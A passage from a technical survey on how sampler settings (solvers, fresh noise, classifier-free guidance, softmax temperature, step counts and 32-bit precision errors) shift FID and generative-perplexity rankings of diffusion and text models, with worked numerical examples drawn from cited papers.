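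A new method's advantage is more convincing if it holds under a competitor's sampler settings. *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local* (2026) reports this check for a training method called GC-REPA, which reached an FID of 1.78 with its own guidance settings and 1.80 with REPA's. REPA itself scored 1.98 after the same amount of training, so nearly all of the gain remained. Two other methods scored 1.80 and 1.82 after longer training. With REPA's settings, GC-REPA only ties the first, and its lead over the second shrinks to about 1%, below the 2% threshold for a conclusive gap. GC-REPA also had the lowest Inception Score of the six methods compared, so even its lead over REPA is specific to FID.

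One remedy for mismatched settings is to compare each model at its own best settings, with equal effort spent on tuning. A ranking that holds across settings is only as informative as the range of settings tested. In the Gaussian example, when the temperature varies between 0.1 and 0.3, model C's distance stays between 0 and 0.14, and model A's between 0.20 and 0.47. These ranges do not overlap, so C always ranks ahead of A, even though A is the correct model. A takes the lead only at temperatures above 0.44.

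## Solvers, injected noise and guidance in diffusion models

Most of the image scores compared above come from diffusion models. Unlike a Langevin chain on a fixed energy function, a diffusion sampler has a target that changes as it removes noise in stages. Its settings include the starting noise level, the formula for each step, the number of steps, the amount of fresh noise added and the strength of guidance. The next section covers similar settings in diffusion models of text.

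### Learning to remove noise

Let t be the noise level, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to a clean image. (Papers usually write σ, but here σ is already the noise scale of a Langevin step.) Training adds noise at random levels to real images and adjusts a network D(x, t) to recover the clean image from the noisy version x. Many clean images could have produced the same x, and the output with the smallest squared error is their average. This average is blurry when t is large and close to a single sharp image when t is small.

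The same output gives the gradient of a log density. If p_t is the distribution of images with noise at level t, then for an ideal network

∇log p_t(x) = (D(x, t) − x)/t².

Statisticians call this Tweedie's formula. A diffusion model therefore supplies the gradient that Langevin dynamics uses, at every noise level and without an energy function. Many diffusion models also shrink the image as they add noise, which changes the formulas below but not the argument.

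### The first noise level

Annealed Langevin dynamics, an early diffusion sampler, runs a short Langevin chain at each noise level, from highest to lowest, starting each chain where the previous one ended. Song and Ermon (2020) studied how to choose its settings in *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models*. The noise in each step matches the step size, so the effective temperature is 1 at every level. The step size η is proportional to t², and Song and Ermon started from η = 0.2t². With that setting, the formula from the section on step size gives a variance 11% too large for a Gaussian of standard deviation t, at every noise level.

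The sampler can finish with one noise-free step, which replaces x with D(x, t). Song and Ermon report that this step often improves FID significantly without visibly changing the images. Two diffusion samplers can therefore get different FID scores because of imperceptible noise.

The first noise level largely controls diversity. If a dataset contains N images, adding noise to it produces a mixture of N Gaussians, one around each image. A chain can move from one image's Gaussian to another's only if the two overlap. Song and Ermon measure the overlap by the share of the density that comes from image j, averaged over noisy versions of image i. For two images a distance d apart, this share is at most

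½ exp(−d²/(8t²)).

At the median distance between CIFAR-10 images, about 18, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁸ at t = 1 and 0.49 at t = 50. At t = 1, a typical other image therefore has practically no effect on a chain near one image.

One experiment ran the sampler with the exact gradient on a mixture of 10,000 Gaussians centred on the CIFAR-10 test images, so network errors could not affect the result. The average distance between two samples was 10.12 when the sampler started at t = 1 and 18.65 when it started at t = 50, compared with a correct value of 17.78. Average distance is a crude measure of diversity, since it could be correct even if some images never appeared, but the 43% shortfall at t = 1 is hard to explain except by lost variety.

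Song and Ermon recommend a first noise level as large as the greatest distance between any two training images. A higher start requires more levels, because neighbouring levels must overlap. For images of CIFAR-10's size, their spacing rule makes each level about 4% lower than the one before, so going from 50 to 0.01 takes more than 200 levels. The earlier settings used ten levels, from 1 to 0.01.

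### Deterministic and stochastic steps

Later samplers usually take one step per noise level. The deterministic kind follows the equation

dx/dt = (x − D(x, t))/t

as t falls to zero. If a cloud of points follows p_t at the start and D is exact, it follows p_t at every later level too. The equation contains no randomness, so the starting noise fully determines the final image. Euler's method, the simplest solver, holds the right-hand side fixed while t drops to a lower level t′:

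x ← (t′/t)x + (1 − t′/t)D(x, t).

Each step thus mixes the current image with the network's estimate of the clean one. A stochastic sampler gives the estimate more weight, which removes too much noise, and then adds some fresh noise ξ:

x ← (t′²/t²)x + (1 − t′²/t²)D(x, t) + (t′/t)√(t² − t′²) ξ.

*Sampler Scheduler for Diffusion Models* (Cheng, 2023) describes stochastic sampling as the deterministic equation plus a Langevin process at the current noise level. With an exact network and very small steps, stochastic and deterministic samplers produce the same distribution.

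The effect of large steps is easy to see when the data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for which the ideal network is D(x, t) = x/(1 + t²). The seven-step runs below start at noise level t = 16, halve it six times and then drop to zero. The 25-step runs divide each halving into four steps. Heun's method makes a trial Euler step, calls the network again at the end of it, and uses the average of the two slopes. It needs two network calls per step, except in the last step, which is a plain Euler step.

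| Sampler | Steps | Network calls | Final spread (correct: 1) | Final spread if every chain starts at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, Euler | 7 | 7 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Deterministic, Euler | 25 | 25 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Deterministic, Heun | 7 | 13 | 1.04 | 0 |
| Stochastic | 7 | 7 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Stochastic | 25 | 25 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Large Euler steps make the samples too similar because they treat D, an average over many possible images, as if it were the final image. A single Euler step from pure noise to t = 0 would return nearly the same blurred average for every chain. The stochastic sampler loses more spread at the same step count because it relies more heavily on D. *DPM-Solver*, discussed below, gives a more general reason to prefer deterministic samplers when steps are few, namely that the randomness itself limits how large a step can be.

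The last column shows why fresh noise can still help. When every chain wrongly starts at zero, the deterministic samplers never recover, but the stochastic ones end up almost where they would have with a correct start. In the same way, fresh noise reduces errors from large steps or faulty network outputs early in the run, provided the later outputs are accurate.

Too much fresh noise causes other errors. Cheng reports that in the EDM experiments, repeatedly adding and removing noise gradually erased detail on every dataset and network tested. Colours also tended to become over-saturated at very low noise levels. The EDM sampler therefore limits the total amount of added noise. The loss of detail is probably due to small network errors that accumulate with each extra round of noise removal, since an ideal network would not cause it.

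Because a trained network is never exact, the deterministic and stochastic samplers converge to somewhat different distributions even with infinitely many steps. The model distribution p is therefore less clearly defined than for an energy-based model. p is commonly defined as the distribution obtained by solving the deterministic equation exactly, but samples from a stochastic sampler can then have a better FID than exact samples from p.

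### FID and the number of network calls

Early diffusion models were slow to sample. The networks in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) were trained with 4,000 noise levels, and sampling with all of them took several minutes per image. Sampling with 100 steps gave nearly the best FID without retraining. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) introduced DDIM, a deterministic sampler whose update is equivalent, up to rescaling, to the Euler step above. DDIM had the best FID at low step counts, but DDPM's stochastic sampler was slightly better at 1,000 steps. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 20 deterministic steps scored about as well as 100 stochastic ones.

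*DPM-Solver* (2022) further reduced the number of network calls. Part of the deterministic equation is linear in x and has an exact solution, so the solver approximates only the part that depends on the network. Its higher-order versions also use several network outputs to estimate how that part changes during a step. On CIFAR-10, DPM-Solver reached an FID of 4.70 with 10 network calls and 2.87 with 20. A general-purpose solver had needed about 60 calls to match 1,000 stochastic steps.

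*Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) introduced EDM and separated the effect of the sampler from that of training. Changing only the sampler improved the FID of an existing network for 64 by 64 ImageNet images from 2.07 to 1.55. Retraining with the paper's other improvements lowered it to 1.36, so sampling alone accounted for nearly three quarters of the total gain.

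A recent comparison of Euler's and Heun's methods shows an FID curve levelling off. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* applied both to one EDM network for CIFAR-10, scoring 25,000 images each time:

| Stated NFE | FID, Euler | FID, Heun |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.57 | 4.00 |
| 25 | 5.99 | 2.79 |
| 50 | 3.83 | 2.79 |
| 100 | 3.16 | 2.79 |

NFE is the number of network calls per sample, but the NFE figures for Heun may be numbers of steps. Ten calls would allow only about five Heun steps, and an FID of 4.00 from so few would be surprisingly good. Cheng got 11.90 from Heun with 24 calls on a similar network, although different noise levels could explain part of the gap. If the figures are steps, the Heun runs used 19, 49, 99 and 199 calls. Heun would still be more efficient than Euler, with an FID of 4.00 from 19 calls against Euler's 5.99 from 25, and 2.79 from 49 calls against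 Euler's 3.16 from 100.

Some of the remaining 2.79 comes from scoring only 25,000 images, although the paper attributes all of it to the trained network because extra steps no longer help. A flat curve shows only that one solver has converged, and a stochastic sampler may do better. With the same paper's DDPM network, the stochastic sampler overtook the deterministic one at 200 steps, scoring 14.09 against 15.22.

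The main experiment in that paper tested 90 configurations to see whether raising the noise level again partway through a run improves the samples, and none clearly did. For the DDPM network, one oscillating schedule worsened FID by 33 points at 10 steps and by 1.3 at 100, whereas the EDM network was almost unaffected at 50 steps or more. Most of these schedules raised the level by adding back the noise that the network had just estimated, not fresh random noise. In the bell-curve example, such a step would leave chains that started at zero still at zero, so these schedules lack the mechanism that lets a stochastic sampler correct early errors.

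### Comparing solvers at a small budget

Solvers can differ greatly in FID when the sampler makes few network calls. Cheng compared common solvers on the same CIFAR-10 network at 24 calls each, and the worst FID was nearly 12 times the best. Two deterministic solvers related to DPM-Solver scored 1.97 and 2.02, Heun scored 11.90, and three stochastic solvers scored 3.14, 18.63 and 23.14.

Cheng proposed using stochastic steps early, when errors can still be corrected, and deterministic steps late, when fresh noise would blur details. This combination scored 1.899, compared with 1.914 for a combination of only deterministic solvers. The difference is less than 1%, below the 2% threshold that Dufour and colleagues suggest, so it is not good evidence that the early noise helped.

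In *Are First-Order Diffusion Samplers Really Slower?*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five solvers using 4 to 10 network calls. On an unconditional EDM network for CIFAR-10, the third-order solver UniPC-3 had the worst FID with 4 calls (111.60) and the best with 10 (2.86). A higher-order solver extrapolates from earlier network outputs, which is accurate when the steps are small enough but can be very inaccurate when they are large.

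DDIM calls the network at the start of each step, while their own solver first estimates where the step will end and calls the network there. To leading order, the errors of ideal versions of these two methods are equal and opposite. In the bell-curve example, Euler steps make the samples too narrow, and steps using the end-of-step output make them slightly too wide. With only 4 calls to the CIFAR-10 network, their solver scored 25.02, compared with 67.03 for DDIM and 33.77 for the best of the older solvers.

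The choice of solver also changed the ranking of two networks. EDM2-S and EDM2-L are a smaller and a larger version of EDM's successor, and the table gives their FIDs on 64 by 64 ImageNet pictures with 10 calls:

| Solver | EDM2-S | EDM2-L |
|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 9.85 | 8.76 |
| DPMSolver-2 | 4.26 | 3.98 |
| DPMSolver-3 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| UniPC-3 | 2.71 | 3.05 |
| Jiao and colleagues' solver | 2.51 | 2.56 |

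The larger network scores better with the first two solvers, ties with the third and scores worse with UniPC-3. The difference in the last row is too small to show which network is better. Jiao and colleagues left out some standard refinements, such as using a lower-order formula for the final steps, so the older solvers might do better in their usual implementations. The reversal still shows that ten calls are too few for these scores to reflect the networks alone.

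### Simulating particle detectors

In particle physics, researchers can check a sampler against several physical quantities instead of image features. *Choose Your Diffusion* (Jiang, Qian and Qu, 2024) used diffusion models to imitate Geant4, the standard software for simulating particles passing through a detector. One dataset contained showers of secondary particles produced by electrons in a calorimeter, a detector that measures energy, with each shower recorded as 6,480 energy readings.

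They used three measures, and lower is better for each:

- AUC measures how well a classifier tells generated showers from Geant4's using summary features such as shower width. A value of 50 means that it does no better than guessing.
- Separation power compares histograms of one quantity, the total energy recorded in the shower divided by the energy of the incoming electron.
- Fréchet Particle Distance (FPD) is a counterpart of FID for particle data.

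| Sampler | Steps | AUC | Separation power × 100 | FPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM, with fresh noise | 400 | 52.6 | 0.16 | 0.021 |
| Restart | 36 | 54.0 | 0.73 | 0.025 |
| LMS | 36 | 56.0 | 6.65 | 0.095 |
| DPM++ | 25 | 56.8 | 2.52 | 0.113 |

LMS and DPM++ are both deterministic solvers. LMS has a better AUC and FPD, though its FPD advantage is close to the measurement uncertainty. DPM++ has less than half the separation power of LMS, so its energy ratios are much closer to Geant4's. Physicists use the energy ratio to work out a particle's true energy from the energy the detector recorded, so DPM++ would be the better choice for that purpose despite its worse AUC. The step counts also differ, so this comparison is between complete sampler settings rather than solvers alone.

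The ranking doesn't always depend on the measure. EDM's sampler with 400 steps is best on all three measures, although it requires far more computation. The Restart sampler adds a large amount of fresh noise partway through the run and then removes it deterministically, sometimes repeating this several times. On a second dataset, of jets (narrow sprays of particles), Restart came first on all five measures for both kinds of jet. Jiang and colleagues conclude that no sampler offers both the best quality and the shortest running time. Restart also has more settings to tune, and they know of no principled way to choose them.

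### Classifier-free guidance

Solvers and fresh noise affect how closely the samples follow the learned distribution. Guidance deliberately changes the target. In classifier-free guidance, the network learns to remove noise both with a class label or prompt c and without one, and the sampler replaces its output with

D_w(x, t) = D(x, t) + w[D(x, t, c) − D(x, t)].

Here w is the guidance scale, and w = 1 gives the ordinary output for the label. By Tweedie's formula and Bayes' rule, the corresponding gradient is

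∇log p_t(x|c) + (w − 1)∇log p_t(c|x).

The second term moves the image towards regions where the label is easier to recognise. No separate classifier is needed, because the difference between the two network outputs contains this gradient.

Suppose a dataset and each class within it follow bell curves, and the overall variance is 1, half from differences between class centres and half from variation within each class. Each class then has standard deviation 0.71 around its centre μ. With exact network outputs and very small deterministic steps, guidance changes the standard deviation to 0.71^w, which is 0.5 at w = 2 and 0.25 at w = 4. At w = 2 the centre also moves from μ to 1.62μ. Guidance narrows each class and pushes it away from the rest of the data, whereas lowering the temperature of the class distribution would only narrow it.

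These samples also don't follow the distribution given by the gradient formula at t = 0, which for w = 2 is a bell curve centred at 1.33μ with a standard deviation of 0.58. Even a perfect solver would not produce this distribution, because the guided distributions at different noise levels are not noisy versions of one another.

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) varied the guidance scale on 64 by 64 and 128 by 128 ImageNet images, scoring 50,000 images at each of 41 settings. The paper's scale starts at 0, so the values given here add 1 to match the formula above. At a scale of 1.3, the 128 by 128 model had a better FID than an earlier diffusion model guided by a separate classifier. Over most of the range up to 5, increasing the scale worsened FID and raised the Inception Score, as individual images became more faithful to their class and the set became less varied.

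The paper compares this trade-off to truncation in generative adversarial networks (GANs) such as StyleGAN. Before guidance existed, GAN researchers were already using truncation to trade diversity for quality without retraining, by restricting the random code that enters the generator. Guidance instead changes the direction of each sampling step.

The scale with the best FID varies widely between models. For a 557-million-parameter network on 256 by 256 ImageNet pictures, *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (2024) found the lowest FID, 3.21, at a scale of about 1.3, where the Inception Score was 220.6. *Equivalent Flows, Unequal Learning* (2026) tested scales from 1 to 3 on three sizes of another model:

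| Model | Scale with lowest FID | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLT-B (smallest) | 3.0 | 2.70 | 213.89 |
| JLT-L | 2.3 | 1.47 | 255.28 |
| JLT-H (largest) | 2.2 | 1.19 | 271.96 |

The smallest model needed the most guidance, as one would expect if guidance partly compensates for the network's errors. Its best guidance scale was the highest one tested, so a larger scale might improve its FID. Using one scale for all three models would put at least some of them at a disadvantage.

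The best guidance scale also depends on the metric, as in the MeanFlow test. A Fréchet distance based on newer image features, such as DINOv2's, may be lowest at a different scale, because those features respond differently to a loss of variety or a change in colour.

### Guidance at some noise levels only

The guidance scale doesn't have to stay constant during sampling. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, found that guidance is harmful at high noise levels, useful at middle levels and largely unnecessary at low ones. Restricting it to the middle levels improved the best FID on ImageNet at 512 by 512 resolution from 1.81 to 1.40. It also saves computing time, because the sampler can skip the unconditional network call at the other levels.

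The harm at high noise levels may arise because the image's overall layout is still undecided, and strong guidance could then push many images of a class towards the same composition. At middle noise levels, guidance can make the object clearer while removing less variety.

Two samplers with the same nominal guidance scale may therefore apply very different amounts of guidance. To account for this, *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) varies each method's strength and compares the resulting curves. For images generated from class labels, the curves plot FID against a classifier's accuracy in recognising the intended class. The paper's method, which learns how strongly to guide at each noise level, had the lowest FID of the methods tested on DiT-XL/2. On EDM2-S, guidance over a limited interval had a slightly better FID, but the learned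 schedule had higher classification accuracy and a higher Inception Score.

Guidance now improves the best models' FID much less than it did a few years ago. In the published results that *SWIFT* (2026) lists for 256 by 256 ImageNet images, guidance lowers DiT's FID from 9.62 to 2.27, but it lowers the FID of the paper's own model only from 1.15 to 0.99. The smaller gain suggests that newer networks leave fewer errors for guidance to correct. However, one of the unguided scores, 1.34, is from a model that runs without classifier-free guidance but still uses internal guidance, another way of steering the samples.

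## Temperature, step count and numerical precision in text models

Text generators have settings similar to those of image samplers. Temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours likely words, and diffusion models of text also let the user choose the number of steps. The numerical precision of the random numbers can also affect results, and for a time it made one family of text models look much better than it was.

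### Softmax temperature

Most language models are autoregressive, which means that they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the tokens before it. *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) calls this a natural way to split a difficult task into easier steps. At each position the network gives every token i in its vocabulary a score s_i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

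π_i = exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ).

Here τ is the softmax temperature, normally 1 during training. Sampling at another temperature raises each probability to the power 1/τ and renormalises. The effective temperature T changes the density of an energy-based model in the same way. If one token is twice as probable as another at τ = 1, it is four times as probable at τ = 0.5. As τ approaches zero, the chance of picking the most probable token approaches 1.

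*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) shows samples from a model of news text at several temperatures (τ). At τ = 2 the grammar breaks down. At τ = 1 the sentences are grammatical but often don't make sense as a whole, and at τ = 0.7 they are good and varied. At τ = 0 the model produces the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

Lowering the temperature token by token gives a different distribution from lowering it over whole texts. Suppose a text starts with A (60%) or B (40%), and A has two equally likely endings while B has only one. The three complete texts have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole texts raises the B text to 47%. Applying it to each token lowers the B text to 31% and raises the other two to 35% each, because the first token's probabilities are adjusted without accounting for the later split between A's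 endings. Caccia and colleagues note that token-level cooling removes too much variety at the beginning of sentences, but cooling whole texts exactly is intractable.

### Text GANs and a cooled language model

Temperature had already confused a comparison of text models before diffusion models of text became common. From 2017, several groups trained text generators as GANs, in which the generator learns to fool a second network that tries to tell generated text from real text. One popular test used artificial data from a fixed network with random weights. Because researchers had this network, they could calculate the probability it assigned to each generated text. The score was the average negative log-probability, so lower was better.

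Four GANs had published scores between 6.91 and 8.74, where lower is better. Caccia and colleagues list an ordinary language model at 9.40 with temperature τ = 1, worse than all four GANs, and at 5.50 with τ = 0.4, better than all four. At τ = 0.001 its score improves further, to 4.58, although it must then produce nearly the same text every time. The score doesn't measure diversity, so these results don't prove that the language model is better. They show that a GAN could lead simply because its training produced a more concentrated distribution, which Caccia and colleagues describe as a different "implicit" temperature.

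*Language GANs Falling Short* varied the temperature of every model and compared quality and diversity together. It reports that the language model equalled the competing model CoT on artificial data and beat all the GANs on real text at every level of diversity. The later *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) used the same kind of temperature sweep and found its GAN slightly ahead of a language model on a Fréchet distance for text. A second pair of scores suggested that the language model's samples were more diverse, so the ranking still depended on the measure.

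### Filling in several tokens at once

Discrete diffusion models don't have to generate text from left to right. In the masked version, training hides a random share of the tokens in real text and teaches the network to predict them. Generation starts with a fully masked text. At each step, the network predicts token probabilities for every masked position, and the sampler fills some of those positions. With the usual schedule, it fills each masked position with probability 1/k when k steps remain. Filled positions never change.

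An autoregressive model takes 1,024 steps to write 1,024 tokens. A masked model can do it in 8 steps by filling about 128 positions at a time, but it draws the tokens within a step independently. Suppose two neighbouring masks should become "New York" with probability 0.6 and "Los Angeles" with probability 0.4. If the sampler fills both at once, it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" 48% of the time. Filling them in separate steps prevents this mistake because the second prediction takes the first word into account.

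A low temperature partly hides the problem. At τ = 0.5 the mixed names appear 43% of the time. Near zero they disappear, but Los Angeles disappears too. Lowering the temperature can therefore make few-step samples more coherent but less varied.

*CANDI* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes a model designed to reduce these independence errors. The model adds Gaussian noise to the tokens it hides and refines all unfinished positions together during sampling. It outperforms MDLM, a standard masked model, with few network calls, matches it at 64 calls, and does slightly worse with more. We would expect this pattern if independence errors matter most when each step fills many positions.

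### Generative perplexity and unigram entropy

For most discrete diffusion models, researchers can calculate only a bound on the probability of a given text. They usually compare samples instead, by generative perplexity. A separate reference language model R, typically GPT-2 Large, scores each generated text x of n tokens:

generative perplexity = exp( ⟨−log R(x)⟩_q / n ),

where q is again the sampler distribution. A value of 20 means that R predicts the tokens about as well as a uniform guess among 20 options. Lower values mean more predictable text.

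To see how diversity enters the score, write

−log R(x) = −log q(x) + log[q(x)/R(x)].

Averaged over samples from q, the first term on the right is the entropy H(q), and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to R. Hence

generative perplexity = exp( KL(q‖R)/n + H(q)/n ).

Both terms are in nats (units of the natural logarithm) per token. If the divergence stays the same and the entropy falls by 0.3 nats per token, the perplexity is multiplied by e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74. This is a 26% drop, for instance from 60 to 44, although the samples are no closer to the reference distribution. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) uses this relation to explain why small changes in diversity can have large effects on the score.

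Ordinary perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text, doesn't have this problem because its entropy term is the entropy of the data, which is the same for every model. In generative perplexity, the term is the entropy of the generator under test. Franca and Tong (2026) prove in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that the best possible score goes to a generator that always repeats the text to which R assigns the highest probability. This score is better than that of a perfect copy of R. A less extreme loss of diversity can leave the score unchanged. This would happen if a copy of R never produced half of R's possible texts and the missing half was as predictable as the rest.

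Papers therefore often report unigram entropy as well. It is

−Σ_w f_w log f_w,

where f_w is the share of a sample's tokens that are the token w, and authors average it over samples. A text that repeats one token scores 0, and a text of 1,024 different tokens scores 6.93. Pynadath and colleagues found that most texts in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages widely used to train small models, fall between 5.2 and 5.7.

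Unigram entropy is only a stand-in for the entropy in the formula. In Franca and Tong's tests, real OpenWebText had a generative perplexity of 17.1, or 2.84 nats per token. The divergence can't be negative, so the true entropy is at most 2.84 nats, but the unigram entropy was 5.48. Unigram entropy is higher because word order makes many words easy to predict, and unigram entropy ignores it. It also ignores whether the samples differ from one another.

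Franca and Tong exploited both gaps with a program that has no neural network. It cycles through the 400 most common tokens and produces the same nonsense every time. Its true entropy is zero, but its unigram entropy is 5.93, higher than that of real text, and its generative perplexity is 19.6. With shorter lists of tokens, the program's unigram entropy falls within the range of the trained models they tested, and its perplexity falls to between 4.7 and 7.1, far better than real text. This is probably because GPT-2 predicts the list easily once it starts to repeat.

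A trained model can fail in a similar way. CoBit-M, a diffusion model, had the lowest generative perplexity (19.3) of the 12 trained generators compared on OpenWebText, and a normal unigram entropy of 5.39. But its samples shared far more phrases with one another than real texts do, and it ranked last on average across six measures that compare sets of samples with real text. More sampling steps lowered its perplexity but moved its samples further from the real text on one of those measures.

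Pynadath and colleagues acknowledge the gap but argue that unigram entropy should still rank models correctly, because it approximates an upper bound on the true entropy. An upper bound alone doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, as the repeating program shows. Their assumption is more plausible when comparing one model at several temperatures, since lowering the temperature normally lowers both kinds of entropy.

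### Three rankings of the same models

*CANDI* first reported that small temperature changes can reverse a ranking, and *Generative Frontiers* adds the unigram entropies. The comparison covers three models: CANDI, MDLM and Duo, a diffusion model that corrupts text with random tokens instead of masks. The settings below gave three different rankings by generative perplexity without any change to the weights. Each cell gives the softmax temperature, followed by the unigram entropy with 8 and with 128 network calls.

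| Setting | MDLM | Duo | CANDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.925: 5.49, 5.53 | 1.0: 5.57, 5.42 | 0.875: 5.38, 5.27 |
| Second | 1.0: 5.89, 5.67 | 0.9: 5.07, 5.28 | 0.925: 5.62, 5.45 |
| Third | 0.9: 5.34, 5.33 | 1.0: 5.57, 5.53 | 0.95: 5.74, 5.57 |

In each row, a different model has the lowest temperature, and that model also has the lowest entropy. With 128 calls, all nine entropies are within the normal range for OpenWebText, so a reader who saw only one row would have no obvious reason to distrust it.

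The evidence is less clear with few calls. In the second setting, the entropies of MDLM and Duo differ by 0.82 nats at 8 calls, although Pynadath and colleagues describe the entropies as within about 0.3 nats of each other, and both fall outside the normal range. The table also lists Duo twice at temperature 1.0, with entropies of 5.42 and 5.53 at 128 calls, so differences of about 0.1 in this table may not be meaningful.

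Pynadath, Shi and Zhang's blog version of *Generative Frontiers* (2026) gives perplexities for another set of temperatures, again at 128 calls, and for the same models after matching their unigram entropies:

| Model | Perplexity (unigram entropy) | Perplexity at entropy 5.432 |
|---|---|---|
| Duo | 27.4 (4.833) | 57.3 |
| MDLM | 43.8 (5.300) | 60.6 |
| CANDI | 44.8 (5.248) | 67.0 |

The order stays the same here, but Duo's lead over MDLM shrinks from 37% to 5%. Most of its apparent advantage came from generating less varied text. Comparing models by their whole curves of perplexity against entropy, called frontiers, avoids relying on a single temperature for each model.

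The figures also show that unigram entropy only loosely tracks the entropy in the formula. MDLM's unigram entropy rises by 0.13 nats between the two columns. If true entropy rose by the same amount and the divergence stayed fixed, MDLM's perplexity would rise by 14%, but it rises by 38%. Either the true entropy changes more than the unigram entropy, or the divergence changes too. The rule that a 0.3-nat drop in entropy lowers perplexity by 26% is exact for true entropy at fixed divergence, but applying it to unigram entropy can badly underestimate the change in perplexity.

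The number of steps can change perplexity with little effect on unigram entropy. Pynadath and colleagues report that, at a fixed temperature of 0.85, CANDI's perplexity fell from 71.4 with 16 calls to 50.6 with 32 and 43.9 with 64, while its unigram entropy fell only from 5.29 to 5.24. This is consistent with fewer independence errors. They also found that, beyond 128 calls, none of the three models improved much and adjusting the temperature gave about the same results as adding steps.

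### An error in 32-bit sampling

Early papers on masked diffusion reported that, with enough steps, these models had lower generative perplexity than comparable autoregressive models. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a numerical error caused this result.

With the original software, the masked models overtook the autoregressive one at around 2,000 steps, and their perplexity fell below 15 near 50,000 steps. This was suspicious because the texts had 1,024 tokens, so a run of 2,000 steps already fills only about half a token per step on average. Independence errors should be small at that point, and further steps should have changed little. But the unigram entropy kept falling, and one sample made with 50,000 steps consisted largely of the word "lane".

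The error came from how the software made random choices. The Gumbel-max trick draws one of several options with probabilities π_i. For each option, the program draws a uniform random number u_i between 0 and 1 and calculates g_i = −log(−log u_i). It then picks the option with the largest log π_i + g_i. At a masked position, the options are all the tokens in the vocabulary plus staying masked.

An improbable option can be chosen only if its g_i is very large, which requires a u_i extremely close to 1. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so g_i can't exceed 16.64. With 64 bits the limit is 36.74, high enough to make the error negligible.

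The limit matters here because each step is so unlikely to fill a given position. Suppose the network gives a token a probability of 0.1%. With 2,048 steps left, the chance of filling the position with that token in the next step should be 0.001/2,048, or about one in two million. Zheng and colleagues derived an exact formula for the distorted probabilities. When staying masked is by far the likeliest option, it reduces to approximately

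π′ ≈ π · exp(−2⁻²⁴/π),

where π is the correct chance of choosing the token in that step. The table shows how much of this chance remains.

| Probability predicted by the network | 2,048 steps left | 50,000 steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 1% | 99% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 89% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 30% | about 0% |

Rare tokens lose the most probability, much as they would at a lower temperature. Adding steps makes the loss worse and moves the sampler further from the model's distribution, whereas more steps normally bring it closer.

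The error also changes the order in which positions fill up. If the network assigns nearly all the probability to one token, the position keeps almost all of its chance of being filled. If the network spreads its prediction evenly over 1,000 tokens, each has a probability of 0.1%, and with 50,000 steps left the position keeps only 5% of that chance. The sampler therefore fills the predictable positions first. Zheng and colleagues consider this the main cause of the lost diversity, because the effect accumulates over many steps.

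They support this explanation with a sampler that picks the next position uniformly at random and then draws only that position's token. In theory, it is equivalent to the original sampler run with infinitely many steps, but 32-bit numbers cause it no notable problem. Autoregressive models avoid the problem for a similar reason. They never divide a token's probability by the number of steps, so even a token with a probability of 0.01% keeps 99.9% of that probability.

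Some samplers first fill in the positions where the network is most confident. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* reports that softening this preference, with a second temperature for choosing positions, makes samples differ more from one another.

To test whether the limit on g_i was really to blame, Zheng and colleagues generated eight samples with each of three versions of the software, using 2,048 steps:

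| Version of the software | Unigram entropy | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected (64-bit) | 5.66 | 126.11 |
| Original (32-bit) | 5.17 | 31.24 |
| Corrected, but with the 32-bit limit imposed | 5.12 | 28.64 |

Eight samples are few, but the fourfold difference is large, and the third version reproduces it by changing only the limit. The 32-bit entropy of 5.17 is just below the normal range for web text, so it would have been easy to miss.

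In larger tests with 64-bit sampling, the entropies of all the models returned to between 5.6 and 5.7. The masked models had perplexities of around 100, compared with less than 40 for the autoregressive model, so correcting the sampler reversed the published ranking. Zheng and colleagues then lowered the softmax temperature of the corrected masked model to between 0.8 and 1.0. This gave a slightly better trade-off between perplexity and entropy than the faulty sampler, with less computation, but the autoregressive model remained well ahead. A blog post from NVIDIA, where several of the researchers worked, recommends reporting this trade-off instead of perplexity alone.

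Pynadath and colleagues used 64-bit sampling for their vocabulary experiments with CANDI, citing Zheng and colleagues' finding. Franca and Tong ask authors to state the precision they used. In 2026 they ran each model with its official software and recommended settings, and their results are close to the corrected ones. MDLM had a generative perplexity of 110.5 and an autoregressive model 35.3, at nearly equal unigram entropies of 5.64 and 5.58. The autoregressive model also had a better average rank than MDLM across the six measures that compare sets of samples with real text.

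## Measuring a model without drawing samples from it

The 32-bit error changed the scores of text models whose weights stayed the same. A score computed from only the trained model and real data avoids such problems because it needs no generated samples. For an energy-based model, we can estimate the normalizing constant Z and calculate the probability of real examples not used in training. We can also use only the gradient of log p with respect to the input, which doesn't depend on Z.

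### Annealed importance sampling

A model's held-out likelihood is the average of log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z over real examples left out of its training data. It is measured in nats, and a model that scores 1 nat higher gives a typical example e ≈ 2.7 times the probability. Computing the energy E(x) takes one pass through the network, so only log Z is hard to compute.

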